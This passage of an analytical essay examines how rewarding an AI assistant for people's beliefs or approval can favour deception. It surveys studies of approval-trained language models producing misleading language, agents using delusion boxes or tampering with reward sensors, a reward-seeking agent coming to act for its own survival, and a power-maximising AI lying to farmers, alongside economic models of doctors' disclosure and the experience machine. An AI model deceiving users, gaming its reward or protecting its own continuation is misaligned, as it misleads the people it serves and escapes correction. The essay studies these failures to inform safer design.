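The NumPy cases have no such ambiguity, because only one log has two possible explanations and the evaluator's judgments of other logs determine what each step is worth. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the learner's model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the return it infers. If several rewards fit the evaluator's judgments, however, the learner can choose one that produces a worse policy than ordinary training does.

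This is good evidence that a better model of the evaluator can remove an accidental reward for deception, but weak evidence that designers could do this for real evaluators, whose beliefs nobody could write down as a short table of probabilities. Lang and colleagues suggest that a practical version should model people's expectations about the features that matter to them, as Lang and Forré later tried to do. Designers could also pay for some evaluations in which the evaluator sees everything.

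### Language models trained for approval

Chatbot makers train their models on ratings from people who often can't check the answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a language model before and after such training, measuring four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). After training, more than 80 percent of answers received the top rating of 5, an increase of 48 percent over the original model. On a test called Marketplace, all four kinds became much more common.

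If training rewards perceived return, one would expect both ratings and misleading language to rise. But the comparison doesn't show that the raters gave high marks because the answers misled them. They may have liked a confident style that also tends to include rhetoric and unsupported claims. Giving some raters the relevant facts would help separate these explanations. If misleading language earns high ratings by creating false beliefs, it should stop earning them from raters who know the facts. Lang and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as more direct evidence that training can produce deception when evaluators see too little or have too little time.

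### Agents that deceive themselves

An agent can also raise its score by corrupting its own information. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) traces the word "wireheading" to experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between an agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. The program can replace anything the agent would otherwise have observed. Ring and Orseau argue, mostly without full proofs, that three of the four kinds of agent they consider would use it:

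- An agent that seeks reward makes the box show the maximum reward of 1. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- An agent with a goal that it checks by observation makes the box show the goal achieved.
- An agent that seeks to predict its observations makes the box show something easy to predict.
- An agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because its own program can't teach it anything about the world outside.

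A deluded agent may still be harmful. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program, the reward-seeking agent came to behave as if survival were its only goal, since it can collect the false reward only while its program remains intact.

Hibbard proposes calculating utility from a model of the world instead of from observations. The agent first finds the model that best explains everything it has done and observed, then scores the states in that model. For example, Hibbard can't see the pet dogs, which are probably resting in the kitchen, but judges them reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what Hibbard sees but not this judgment. Similarly, an agent that programs a delusion box knows that the pictures are false, so they don't improve the world in its model.

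Hibbard's proposal requires designers to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, in terms the agent can later match to something in that model. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples rather than a general proof. The agent's model must also be accurate, though *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

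*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) extends the idea to an agent that doesn't yet know what to value. A person, called the principal, sees the state and sends a reward, but the agent can tamper with the sensor that receives it. The agent treats the reward it observes as evidence about what the principal wants.

This alone doesn't prevent tampering. In one example, a chess-playing agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a loss is worth −1 to the principal and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. The agent can also reach a neutral position worth 0. It does best by losing on purpose and setting its sensor to show 1. Only a principal who likes losses would send that reward, so the agent becomes certain that it has done well.

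Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions that don't bias its evidence. For every state an action might lead to, the rewards the agent predicts it will observe must have the same probabilities as the rewards it thinks the principal might send. Any particular reward may change the agent's beliefs about what the principal wants, but those beliefs can't change on average. This is Bayes plausibility again, applied to the agent's beliefs instead of the person's. Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking in a fridge, where you learn something from seeing milk but not from deciding to look.

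A deliberate loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation in which an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum. The restricted agent learned what the possible rewards implied and, under most settings, could choose only states with a working sensor. Their proof covers a single action, and they leave open how to build an agent whose two sets of predictions agree well enough for the rule to work.

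### An assistant that knows it has misled someone

These remedies keep the machine's beliefs accurate, but not the person's. Suppose an assistant uses Hibbard's method with a reward that counts both the disease and dread of 10b. If it forges a negative result for a carrier, b falls from 0.5 to 0 in its model and its score rises by 5. The model still correctly represents the person as a carrier and the result as false. Its accuracy even helps the assistant predict which forgery the person will believe.

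Everitt and Hutter's rule has a similar gap. Their principal always sees the true state, so their proof doesn't cover a principal whom the agent has misled. Designers could try treating a misled person as another faulty sensor. This might work when the person rates their health, since a carrier who reports being healthy is giving false evidence. But when someone rates how calm they feel after reading a forged letter, the rating is accurate, so a rule against biased evidence gives the assistant no reason to avoid the forgery.

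Everitt and Hutter also found that basing utility on states isn't enough to prevent an agent from deluding itself. A sensor is part of the world, so a function of its reading is also a function of the state, and it gives its highest score to a state with a corrupted sensor. Their solution is to use functions that don't depend on the sensor. The equivalent for the person would be u(s), which doesn't depend on what the person believes. It would give the forgery no reward, but only by giving dread no value.

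Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) treats harm to the people who supply the values as a separate problem, called "corrupting the reward generator", and proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another. This would stop an assistant from gaining by making people easier to please. It helps less against false reassurance, because a person may sincerely want, before any manipulation, to be calm next year. False reassurance would satisfy that wish unless the reward also depends on whether the belief is true or how the person came to hold it.

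### Lying for the sake of the world

A state-based reward can also favour lying, because beliefs affect what people do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that tries to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. For each person, it calculates:

power = log₂ (sum over possible goals of the chance of reaching each goal, squared)

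Someone who can choose between two goals and be sure of reaching either has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If the chance of reaching each goal is only one half, the squared chances add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and power falls to log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit. Squaring the chances gives the AI a reason to make people's options reliable.

Heitzig and Potham warn that this AI might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them with less power. Suppose two farmers share a well. If both hold back, each has an 80 percent chance of achieving either of two goals. If both take all the water they want, the chance falls to 50 percent. But each does even better by taking more while the other holds back, so farmers who understand each other perfectly will both overuse the well. The AI could falsely tell each farmer that the other will block the well in retaliation for overuse. If both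 believe it and hold back, each farmer's power rises from −1 to about 0.36 bits.

The AI's reward contains no term for what the farmers believe. In Heitzig and Potham's equations, people's expectations of one another help predict what they will do, but the AI scores the result by its own best estimate of what people can achieve. Heitzig and Potham predict this kind of manipulation from their analysis but did not test it. In their simulation, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of a person's way.

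They are unsure whether such manipulation would be undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's power overall. They suggest that designers could discourage it by penalizing the gap between how people expect others to behave and how the AI predicts those others will behave. The reward would then depend on people's beliefs, but on their accuracy rather than their pleasantness.

The objection is strong because it shows that removing beliefs from the reward doesn't make an assistant honest. But the two kinds of reward can favour quite different lies. Suppose a person correctly believes they have a 30 percent chance of a treatable illness. A check-up would be worth 4 to them on average, but they keep putting it off and would go only if they thought the chance was 90 percent. Their dread, counted only before any check-up, is 10b. The table shows how each statement would change the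 reward, compared with telling the truth.

| What the assistant says about the risk | Does the person go? | Change in u(s) | Change in R(s, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent, the truth | No | 0 | 0 |
| 90 percent | Yes | +4 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Zero | No | 0 | +3 |

The assistant with u(s) exaggerates the risk to frighten this person into a check-up. Counting dread, as R(s, b) does, prevents this but gives the assistant a reason to falsely reassure them by denying the risk.

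Under u(s), the false belief is only a means of getting the person to the clinic. If the assistant can do that honestly, perhaps by booking an appointment and arranging a lift, exaggerating the risk adds nothing. In the case of the incurable gene, no action depends on what the person believes, so lying earns no reward. Under R(s, b), a calmer belief is part of the goal, so the assistant could gain 3 by telling the person that the check-up is a formality, even after they have agreed to go. It has the least reason not to lie when the person can do nothing with the truth, because the lie then cannot make any decision worse.

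## What an adviser who shares the person's interests would disclose

Suppose hope and dread belong in the reward, and an adviser weighs them exactly as the person does. Suppose also that the person follows Bayes' rule and knows how the adviser decides what to say. The adviser then has no selfish motive and gains nothing on average by deceiving people. Economists who have modelled this situation find that it can still go wrong, depending on whether the adviser decides what to say before or after learning the truth.

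### Deciding what to say in advance

Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, study an adviser who decides beforehand on a policy for what to say. This information policy can leave some messages to chance. The person hears the message, updates their belief and acts. Their reward depends on both the action and the belief, and the adviser picks the policy that makes it highest on average. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) contrasts this kind of information design with Brunnermeier and Parker's approach of looking for the best belief directly.

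If beliefs don't matter for their own sake, the best policy is to tell the person everything. If they do, Lipnowski and Mathevet ask whether the person would want information they couldn't use and, separately, whether they would want it if they could use it. A job candidate about to give a talk may prefer not to hear about typos in the slides if there is no way to correct them, but would want to know if they had a laptop and could fix them.

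One of their formulas describes someone who must choose a plan between 0 and 1 to match a state that is either 0 or 1, and who takes some comfort in uncertainty:

reward = k × b(1 − b) − (plan − state)²

Let b be the probability that the state is 1, and let k be how comforting the person finds uncertainty. The best plan equals b. Suppose k = 0.5 and the odds are even. Without news, the person gets 0.125 of comfort and loses 0.25 through bad planning, for a total of −0.125. With full news, they get 0 if they can change the plan, but −0.25 if the plan must stay at 0.5. So they dislike information in itself but still want it when they can use it. If k = 2, they get 0.25 without news and 0 with full news, so they would rather not know even if they could change the plan.

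| The person's attitude | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Likes information even when it is useless | Tell them everything |
| Likes information when free to use it | Tell them everything |
| Dislikes information even when free to use it | Tell them nothing |
| Dislikes information when it is useless | Depends on how useful it is |

The classes overlap. Anyone who likes useless information also likes useful information, and the person with k = 0.5 belongs to both the second and fourth classes. Some people belong to none of the classes because they welcome some news and dread the rest.

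A person's class depends on how their feelings curve as b rises, just as the shape of a person's dread determines whether they want a gene test. Lipnowski and Mathevet point out that adding a constant multiple of b to the reward would not change the best policy, because no policy can change the average of b. An adviser who commits to a policy therefore needs to know only the curve. This should help a learner, because Eliaz and Spiegler found that choices between tests can reveal the curve.

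### When a recommendation is enough

Advising is hardest when the person dislikes information in itself but needs it to choose well. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that an adviser can serve this person optimally by recommending an action and saying nothing else.

Suppose a scan is equally likely to put the chance of illness at 10, 50 or 90 percent, and treatment makes sense in the last two cases. The patient's dread is 10b², where b is the probability they assign to being ill. If the doctor reports the exact figure, dread in those two cases averages (2.5 + 8.1) / 2 = 5.3. If the doctor says only "have the treatment", the patient puts the chance at 70 percent and feels dread of 4.9. The exact figure is useless to the patient here because the treatment is the same either way.

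People may not follow such advice, because knowing less can change what they want to do. In one of Lipnowski and Mathevet's examples, action 0 gives a utility of 0 and action 1 gives b(1 − b) − 1/9, where b is the person's belief. The person starts at b = 0.6, and precise news would move them to 0.1 or 0.9. At either of those beliefs, action 1 gives 0.09 − 1/9, which is negative, so they choose action 0. If an adviser replaced the news with a constant recommendation of action 0, the person would stay at 0.6, where action 1 gives about 0.13, and would ignore the advice.

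Suppose an adviser starts from the best policy and reduces each message to a recommendation. The person can't gain by disobeying, because if they could, they would do better than under the original policy, which would then not have been the best one. This argument works only when the adviser and the person want the same thing. It also fails for curious people, because someone who has nothing to decide but hates uncertainty learns nothing from hearing "carry on as you are".

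Recommendations can also help people resist temptation. In another example, a client ought to invest but is tempted by a holiday in Hawaii, where there is a 60 percent chance of perfect weather. If the adviser says nothing, the client invests and suffers from thinking about the beach. If instead the adviser recommends the holiday one time in three when the weather is perfect, and recommends investing in all other cases, clients suffer less. Those who take the holiday have no temptation to resist, and those who invest put the chance of perfect weather at 50 percent instead of 60, so investing bothers them less. The published version, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), concludes that a tempted person should not know what they are missing.

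Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that when there are only two states, as with the gene, an adviser should tell a person less the more that person dislikes information. A doctor could then give the fuller account to whichever parent minds information less, and let that parent decide how much to pass on to the other. With three or more states the rule can fail, because the best policy for the more averse person may reveal different information rather than less.

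### All or nothing, and false alarms on purpose

People also dislike changing their minds. Lipnowski and Mathevet model this cognitive dissonance as a penalty of ρ for each unit that a belief moves from its starting point. Suppose the person starts at b = 0.5 and loses the squared error of their plan, as before. Full news always moves the belief by 0.5, so it causes 0.5ρ of discomfort and reduces the planning loss by 0.25. Partial news that moves the belief by 0.25 causes half as much discomfort but reduces the planning loss by only a quarter as much, or 0.0625. Partial news is therefore never the best choice. The adviser should tell this person everything if ρ is below 0.5 and nothing if it is above 0.5.

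The opposite happens with a patient who can respond to mildly bad news but not to very bad news. Suppose k = 9/16 in the earlier formula, 0 means healthy, 1 means ill, and the strongest available treatment corresponds to a plan of 0.6. Of 100 patients, 40 are ill. The best policy is to recommend the strongest treatment to all 40 ill patients and to 10 randomly chosen healthy ones. The other 50 learn that they are healthy.

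| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tell patients nothing | −0.105 |
| Tell every patient the truth | −0.064 |
| Add the 10 false positives | −0.055 |

A patient who hears the recommendation knows that it is wrong one time in five, and this remaining hope is worth more than avoiding unnecessary treatment. Patients know the policy, so they are not deceived. But telling one of the ten healthy patients the truth would raise that patient's reward from −0.27 to 0, and a doctor who cares about the patient will want to do it. If doctors did, the recommendation would come to mean certain illness, and the hope would disappear.

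### Why silence means bad news

Caplin and Leahy had studied a doctor in exactly this position in 2004. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, set out the model. A patient is waiting for an operation, and the doctor knows whether it is low-risk or high-risk and can prove it. Some patients want to know and others would rather wait, and they can show the doctor which kind they are. For those who would rather wait, the feeling beforehand is:

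feeling = h × p − c × (p − ½)²

Here p is the probability the patient assigns to a low-risk operation, h is how much they enjoy hope, and c is how much they dislike certainty. For patients who want to know, the minus sign becomes a plus. The doctor also cares how the operation turns out, but judges that by the true risk, which nothing the doctor says can change.

Suppose the two risks are equally likely and h and c are both 4. A patient who would rather wait feels 2 if they hear nothing, 3 if they learn the risk is low and −1 if they learn it is high. They would feel 1 on average after hearing the truth, which is less than 2, so they would choose a doctor who never tells them the risk.

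A caring doctor cannot keep that promise. A doctor who finds that the risk is low will tell the patient, because the news raises the patient's feeling from 2 to 3. Patients realise this, so they take silence to mean that the risk is high, and it feels as bad as being told. Everybody then learns the truth, including the patients who asked not to. Patients who would rather wait end up with 1 on average instead of 2.

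The cause is h, the patient's tendency to feel better as p rises. If patients got nothing from hope, good news would be as unwelcome as bad, and the doctor could stay silent about both. This tendency makes no difference to an adviser who has committed to a policy, but it prevents an adviser who hasn't from staying silent.

Kőszegi shows in *Emotional Agency* (2006) that the doctor can hide some bad news if the results might not have arrived. Suppose the doctor has them 80 percent of the time and can't prove not having them. Of 100 patients, 40 hear that the risk is low. The other 60 hear nothing, 40 because the doctor is hiding a high risk and 20 because the doctor has no results. Half of those 20 are at low risk, so a patient who hears nothing puts the chance of low risk at one in six and feels about 0.2. That is better than the −1 of learning that the risk is high, so the doctor keeps quiet.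 According to Barigozzi and Levaggi, a doctor giving a second opinion reveals more bad news than the first doctor, because patients find two doctors without a diagnosis more suspicious than one.

When the patient has a decision to make, the doctor may reveal good news and very bad news but hide the news in between. The doctor has to reveal very bad news because the patient would otherwise make a terrible mistake. Kőszegi compares this to someone who overlooks a partner's minor irresponsibility but speaks bluntly when the partner's behavior threatens the marriage.

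### Advice that leans towards hope

Much advice rests on judgement that nobody can verify. In Kőszegi's main model, the doctor sees the patient's condition, sends a message that the patient can't check, and the patient then chooses between two actions. Both want to maximise the same thing:

utility = w × (outcome the patient expects) + (1 − w) × (actual outcome)

The weight w measures how much hope matters. Kőszegi allows for a range of conditions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose half of patients have a cancer that aggressive treatment can help and half do not. Treatment is worth 10 to the first group and −5 to the second, while comfort care is worth 0 to everyone.

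The doctor can convey only a recommendation. If an encouraging phrase made patients more hopeful about treatment, the doctor would always add it, and patients would learn nothing from it. An honest doctor recommends treatment only to the treatable half of patients. These patients feel hope of 10 and the others feel none, so average hope is 5, and the average outcome is also 5.

Now let w be 0.5 and suppose patients trust the advice completely. Recommending treatment to an untreatable patient gives them hope of 10 and an outcome of −5, for a utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Recommending comfort care gives 0, so the doctor recommends treatment out of kindness.

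Patients expect the doctor to recommend treatment to some people it can't help, so they trust the recommendation less. The doctor's temptation to do this disappears once half of the untreatable patients are getting the recommendation. Of 100 patients, 75 are then told they should have treatment, and it can help 50 of them. Each of the 75 feels hope of (2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 5) = 5. For an untreatable patient, the recommendation is now worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0, the same as comfort care, so the doctor has no reason to recommend treatment more often.

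| Weight on hope (w) | Untreatable patients advised to have treatment | Chance that treatment can help, given that advice | Average outcome | Average hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 0% | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 83% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 2/3 or more | 100% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last two columns match because hope is an expectation of the outcome, and a Bayesian's expectations are right on average. Useless treatment makes outcomes worse, so it must also make people less hopeful on average, which is why patients who care more about hope end up with less of it.

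The doctor is still tempted by this manipulation, although it gains nothing on average, because it comforts the patient in the room. The assistants that told every client they were clear of the gene had the same reason. Treatable patients are worse off, because they hear the same words and feel hope of 5 when an honest doctor would have given them 10.

In Kőszegi's full model, the doctor also recommends treatment to patients who fall slightly short of needing it, since the mistake does them little harm. The distortion shrinks when mistakes are more harmful. If useless treatment were worth −10, the doctor with w = 0.5 would no longer gain by recommending it, and the average outcome would rise from 3.75 to 5. The distortion disappears when the right action gives no information about the person's prospects, as when a manager advises an employee whether to learn some new software. It can get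 worse when patients know more. Someone who has heard that hospitals admit only the most serious cases will be terrified by admission, so a kind doctor will hesitate to admit them.

An adviser who acts on the person's behalf can do even more damage. Suppose the only change to the example is that treatable patients get 8 from comfort care. A doctor with w = 0.5 who decides alone will still treat half of the untreatable patients, and patients will average 3.75. They would average 4 if everyone got comfort care, so patients who had a choice would refuse the treatment. Kőszegi's own example is an army whose commanders defend a hopeless city because retreat would crush morale. The soldiers guess the reason, so morale suffers anyway. The army would have done better if its commanders had known nothing and always withdrawn. An AI assistant that books treatments or manages money would be in the same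 position as the commanders.

These results assume that patients account for the doctor's incentives when they interpret the advice. If patients simply believe the advice, a doctor with w = 0.5 recommends treatment to everyone. Outcomes average only 2.5, but everybody feels hope of 10, so utility averages 6.25, higher than the 5 an honest doctor achieves. Kőszegi notes that trusting patients do better than sophisticated ones by this measure, and that a binding rule would never help trusting patients. An adviser with this reward would therefore have a reason to keep people trusting.

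### What doctors do

Doctors often soften bad news. The review *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* cites a study in which physicians expected to give cancer patients a frank estimate of survival only 37 percent of the time, even if patients asked. *Discussing prognosis and treatment goals with patients with advanced cancer* analyses recorded visits in which oncologists often mentioned that a tumour had grown and went straight on to plans for treatment.

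These habits fit both Kőszegi's model and Lipnowski and Mathevet's, in which a doctor does best to give only a recommendation. To tell the two models apart, we would need to know whether doctors recommend treatment too often. The glioblastoma review also describes a study of filmed consultations, in which doctors most often raised the possibility of death when a patient was resisting a recommendation. Kőszegi predicts that doctors will reveal very bad news when the patient might otherwise choose badly, but the study concluded that doctors were bringing up death to assert their professional authority.

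The assumption that patients correct for their doctors' optimism looks doubtful. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* reports that most people with metastatic cancer want to know what to expect, yet half of those with advanced cancer are unaware of their prognosis, and patients with incurable cancer often expect to live longer than their oncologists predict. If patients discounted their doctors' optimism correctly, their estimates would not be too high on average. Some may prefer to stay optimistic. In the survey reported in *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, 61.8 percent wanted the oncologist to look for a way to maintain hope, and 16.9 percent said keeping hope mattered even more than hearing the truth.

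Doctors may also believe their own optimism. *Physicians' clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients* found that 59 percent of doctors' predictions were too optimistic and only 18 percent were accurate. But in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists for worst, likely and best cases for 102 patients with incurable cancer, and the estimates matched actual survival quite well. Honest error can therefore explain some of the overly optimistic advice, but probably not all of it. None of these studies compared the same doctors with and without a binding rule, or patients who cared more and less about hope, as a real test of Kőszegi's prediction would require.

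### Binding the adviser

In the cancer example, a rule that doctors recommend treatment only to treatable patients would restore both health and hope to 5. Kőszegi thinks professional guidelines partly serve this purpose. Such guidelines are limited because nobody can list every case in advance, which is why people consult experts. A cruder rule is to do the same thing whatever the facts. Kőszegi suggests this is why the US Department of Homeland Security kept its terrorism alert high almost permanently after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If alerts had been rare, each one would have caused so much fear that officials would have issued too few.

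A more reliable method is to keep the information from the adviser. Caplin and Leahy concluded that it must be "kept out of the hands of empathic caregivers," as quoted by Barigozzi and Levaggi. Schweizer and Szech describe a way to do this, in which a laboratory mixes the blood of two people at risk and tests the mixture. If each has an even chance of carrying the gene, the mixture is clean a quarter of the time, and both people learn that they are not carriers. Otherwise each should believe they are a carrier with probability 2/3. If dread is 10b², where b is the believed probability of being a carrier, it averages 3.3 after this test, compared with 5 after a precise test and 2.5 after none. The doctor cannot reveal more than the test result, because the doctor knows no more than the patients do.

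Lipnowski and Mathevet defend their assumption of commitment on similar grounds. A regulator can set disclosure rules before anyone knows the facts of a particular case. Where patients have a legal right to see their test results, a doctor can choose which tests to run but cannot hide the results. Such rules matter even where nobody has designed them, because the way doctors disclose information already influences patients' decisions every day (*Information Greenhouse*, 2024).

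These models were built around human advisers, so whether a deployed AI could commit itself by publishing its policy can only be inferred. An AI is in some ways better placed to do this than a doctor, because the same AI talks to millions of people and its makers can settle how it behaves before any of those conversations begins. Auditors could present it with thousands of invented patients, count how often it recommends treatment in hopeless cases, and publish the figure.

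But publishing a policy helps only if the AI follows it. An AI that chooses each sentence by predicting which will give this person the most reward is in the same position as Kőszegi's doctor, whatever its makers have promised. To get 5 instead of 3.75, designers would have to use the reward to compare whole policies before the AI sees anyone's results, and then train the AI to follow the best one. Users would also have to know the policy, and a later update could change it without their noticing.

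Training can also make an AI's advice less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models to give warmer answers. Error rates on safety-critical tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models became more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the users sounded sad. Kőszegi's model predicts a change in this direction when an adviser gives feelings more weight. The parallel is loose because the language models were trained to sound warm rather than rewarded for what users believe, and the error rates don't show whether users would learn to discount what a warm model tells them.

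It would probably be safest to copy the laboratory and keep the result from the assistant. Before a blood test for a gene, the person could choose how much they want to hear, and a simple program could send them only that much. This wouldn't work for someone who asks an assistant whether their novel is any good, because the assistant has to read the novel to answer.

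## What the experience machine shows about valuing beliefs

In Kőszegi's cancer example, patients who fully trust an over-optimistic doctor score higher than patients with an honest one. Whether the trusting patients are really better off depends on what is good for a person, which philosophers call well-being. The best-known test of whether a pleasing false belief adds to well-being is a thought experiment about an imaginary device called the experience machine.

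### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience the person likes. The person floats in a tank with electrodes on their head, convinced that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Nobody outside needs their help, because everybody else can plug in too. Nozick expects people to refuse, and gives three reasons:

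- People want to do certain things, as well as have the experience of doing them.
- They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind nor witty.
- They want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made up.

The wish to be a certain sort of person matters for ego utility. The machine could make someone sure they are courageous without making them so, and if the reward depended only on self-image, they would still receive all of it.

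Nozick then imagines machines that would meet these objections. A transformation machine turns people into whoever they would like to be, and a result machine brings about in the world whatever they would have achieved. He still objects that these machines live people's lives for them. This worry goes beyond false belief, since the owner of a result machine could correctly believe that a great novel now exists and still not have written it. A state-based reward, u(s), captures this loss only if the state includes who did what.

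In 1989 Nozick added a more ordinary case. A parent would not wish a child a happy life in which critics only pretend to admire the child's art, the spouse has secret affairs and the grandchildren's affection is fake. The deceived person enjoys the admiration, fidelity and affection because they think these are real, and they want them to be real.

### An argument against rewarding beliefs alone

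Under g(b), which counts only beliefs, a novelist and someone in a tank who is equally sure of having written the same novel get the same reward. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out a careful version of the argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. It applies to g(b) with little change:

1. If only beliefs matter to how well a person's life goes, a machine that supplies more pleasing beliefs gives them a better life than reality does.
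2. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, still prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that something besides their beliefs matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that is that something besides their beliefs really is good for them.
5. So g(b) leaves out part of what is good for them.

The argument needs step 4 because people can value things that are not good in themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that most people value wealth. It doesn't follow that everyone should. A learner that only has to find out what a person wants can stop at step 3.

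In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) describes students who object that a homeless orphan with no prospects might do well to plug in to the machine. Hawkins replies that they may be right, but that this doesn't defend hedonism. If only experience mattered, life in a perfect machine would be the best life anyone could choose, so the argument against hedonism succeeds if some real life is better.

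### What theories of well-being imply for the reward

Hedonism supports g(b) wherever the pleasure comes from believing something, as it does with hope and pride. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a broader version, preference-hedonism, which ranks states of mind by how much the person prefers them. Near death, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. Preference-hedonists can accept his choice, since both options were states of mind. But they must still say that a partner's affair does a person no harm if the person never discovers it.

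Parfit contrasts this with the success theory, which holds that a person's life goes better when their preferences about it come true, whether or not they find out. Someone who strongly wants others not to deceive them is worse off when somebody does, even if they never suspect it. For preferences like this, the theory supports u(s). But the theory also counts people's preferences about their own minds. Aileen wanted to keep the hope that came with not knowing, so the theory supports R(s, b) in that case.

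The success theory also implies that a high state-based reward does not always mean the person is better off. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it, and it is hard to believe that his own life went better as a result. On this theory, an exile who can never hear from their children is no worse off if an avalanche kills one of them, but is worse off if the children's lives fail because of how the exile raised them. Wentworth's hope that a missing person is living happily resembles Parfit's wish for the stranger. An assistant may have good reason to help the missing person, but doing so benefits that person, not the one who hopes.

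Adding up satisfied desires creates a different danger. Parfit imagines giving someone a lifetime's free supply of a drug that makes them wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant. Counting each satisfied desire would make the addiction a benefit, so Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. If every satisfied desire counted, an assistant could raise the total by creating desires that are easy to satisfy.

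The philosopher James Griffin coined the term "experience requirement" for an idea that hedonists accept and success theorists reject. Hawkins recommends using the term to mean that nothing can make a person better or worse off unless it enters their experience. This requirement rules out u(s), under which undiscovered events can matter, but it doesn't imply g(b). Hawkins describes a view on which facts are good or bad for people only when people know them. A spouse's fidelity might then be worth 1 if known, an affair −1 if known, and either one 0 if unknown. This reward depends on both the fact and the belief, so it has the form R(s, b).

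Fred Feldman tried to save hedonism by adjusting each pleasure for whether the thing it is about is true. In a simple version:

value = pleasure × t

Here t is 1 if the thing is true and a smaller number, say 0.2, if it is false. A machine life with 10 units of pleasure is then worth 2, less than a real life with 6. A review of Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that such adjustments abandon hedonism's guiding idea. Berkovski's *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism* makes the same objection to Feldman and to L. W. Sumner, who holds that happiness is necessary for well-being but counts for less when it rests on false information. Whether the two proposals still count as hedonism needn't matter to a designer. Both are forms of R(s, b), because the same belief earns more when it is true.

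The table adapts Hawkins's comparison of four lives to a person who wants a faithful spouse. A 1 means the person gets the full benefit, and a 0 means they get none.

| Theory | Faithful and trusted | Unfaithful but trusted | Faithful but suspected | Unfaithful and found out | Form of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | g(b) |
| Success theory, counting only the wish for fidelity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | u(s) |
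| Pleasure adjusted for truth | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | R(s, b) |
| Knowledge is the only good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | R(s, b) |

All four theories agree about the case where the spouse is faithful and trusted, and only hedonism gives the deceived person the same score as the person in that case. The judgement that the deceived person is missing something therefore counts against g(b), but it doesn't help choose among the other three theories. The case where the spouse is faithful but suspected is a better test of those. Adjusted pleasure gives this marriage no value, because the suspicious person gets no pleasure from it. Lin (2014) argues in *Pluralism About Well-Being* that at least one basic good can benefit people even when they feel no pleasure, and that adjusted hedonism therefore fails.

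### Who would plug in

Until about 2010, philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse the machine. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard, 2010) challenged the conclusions they drew from this by reversing the choice. According to the wording quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), participants imagined being told that they were already in a machine, and that the operators had connected them by mistake. They could return to their real life, or stay and lose all memory of the conversation. In one version their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and in another they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each version went to 24 students.

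Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, looked for a scenario with fewer biases. Participants advised a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed his time in the machine far more. They had to ignore the effects on Boris's family and say which life would be best for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the survey. The main change was that Boris would be equally happy either way.

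*Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. In a scenario from *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), set in 2062, people get one offer of a permanent place in a machine. A second group also learned that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines.

| Scenario | Share choosing the machine or pill |
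|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 version | 16% |
| A short version of Nozick's machine | 29% |
| The same offer as a pill | 53% |
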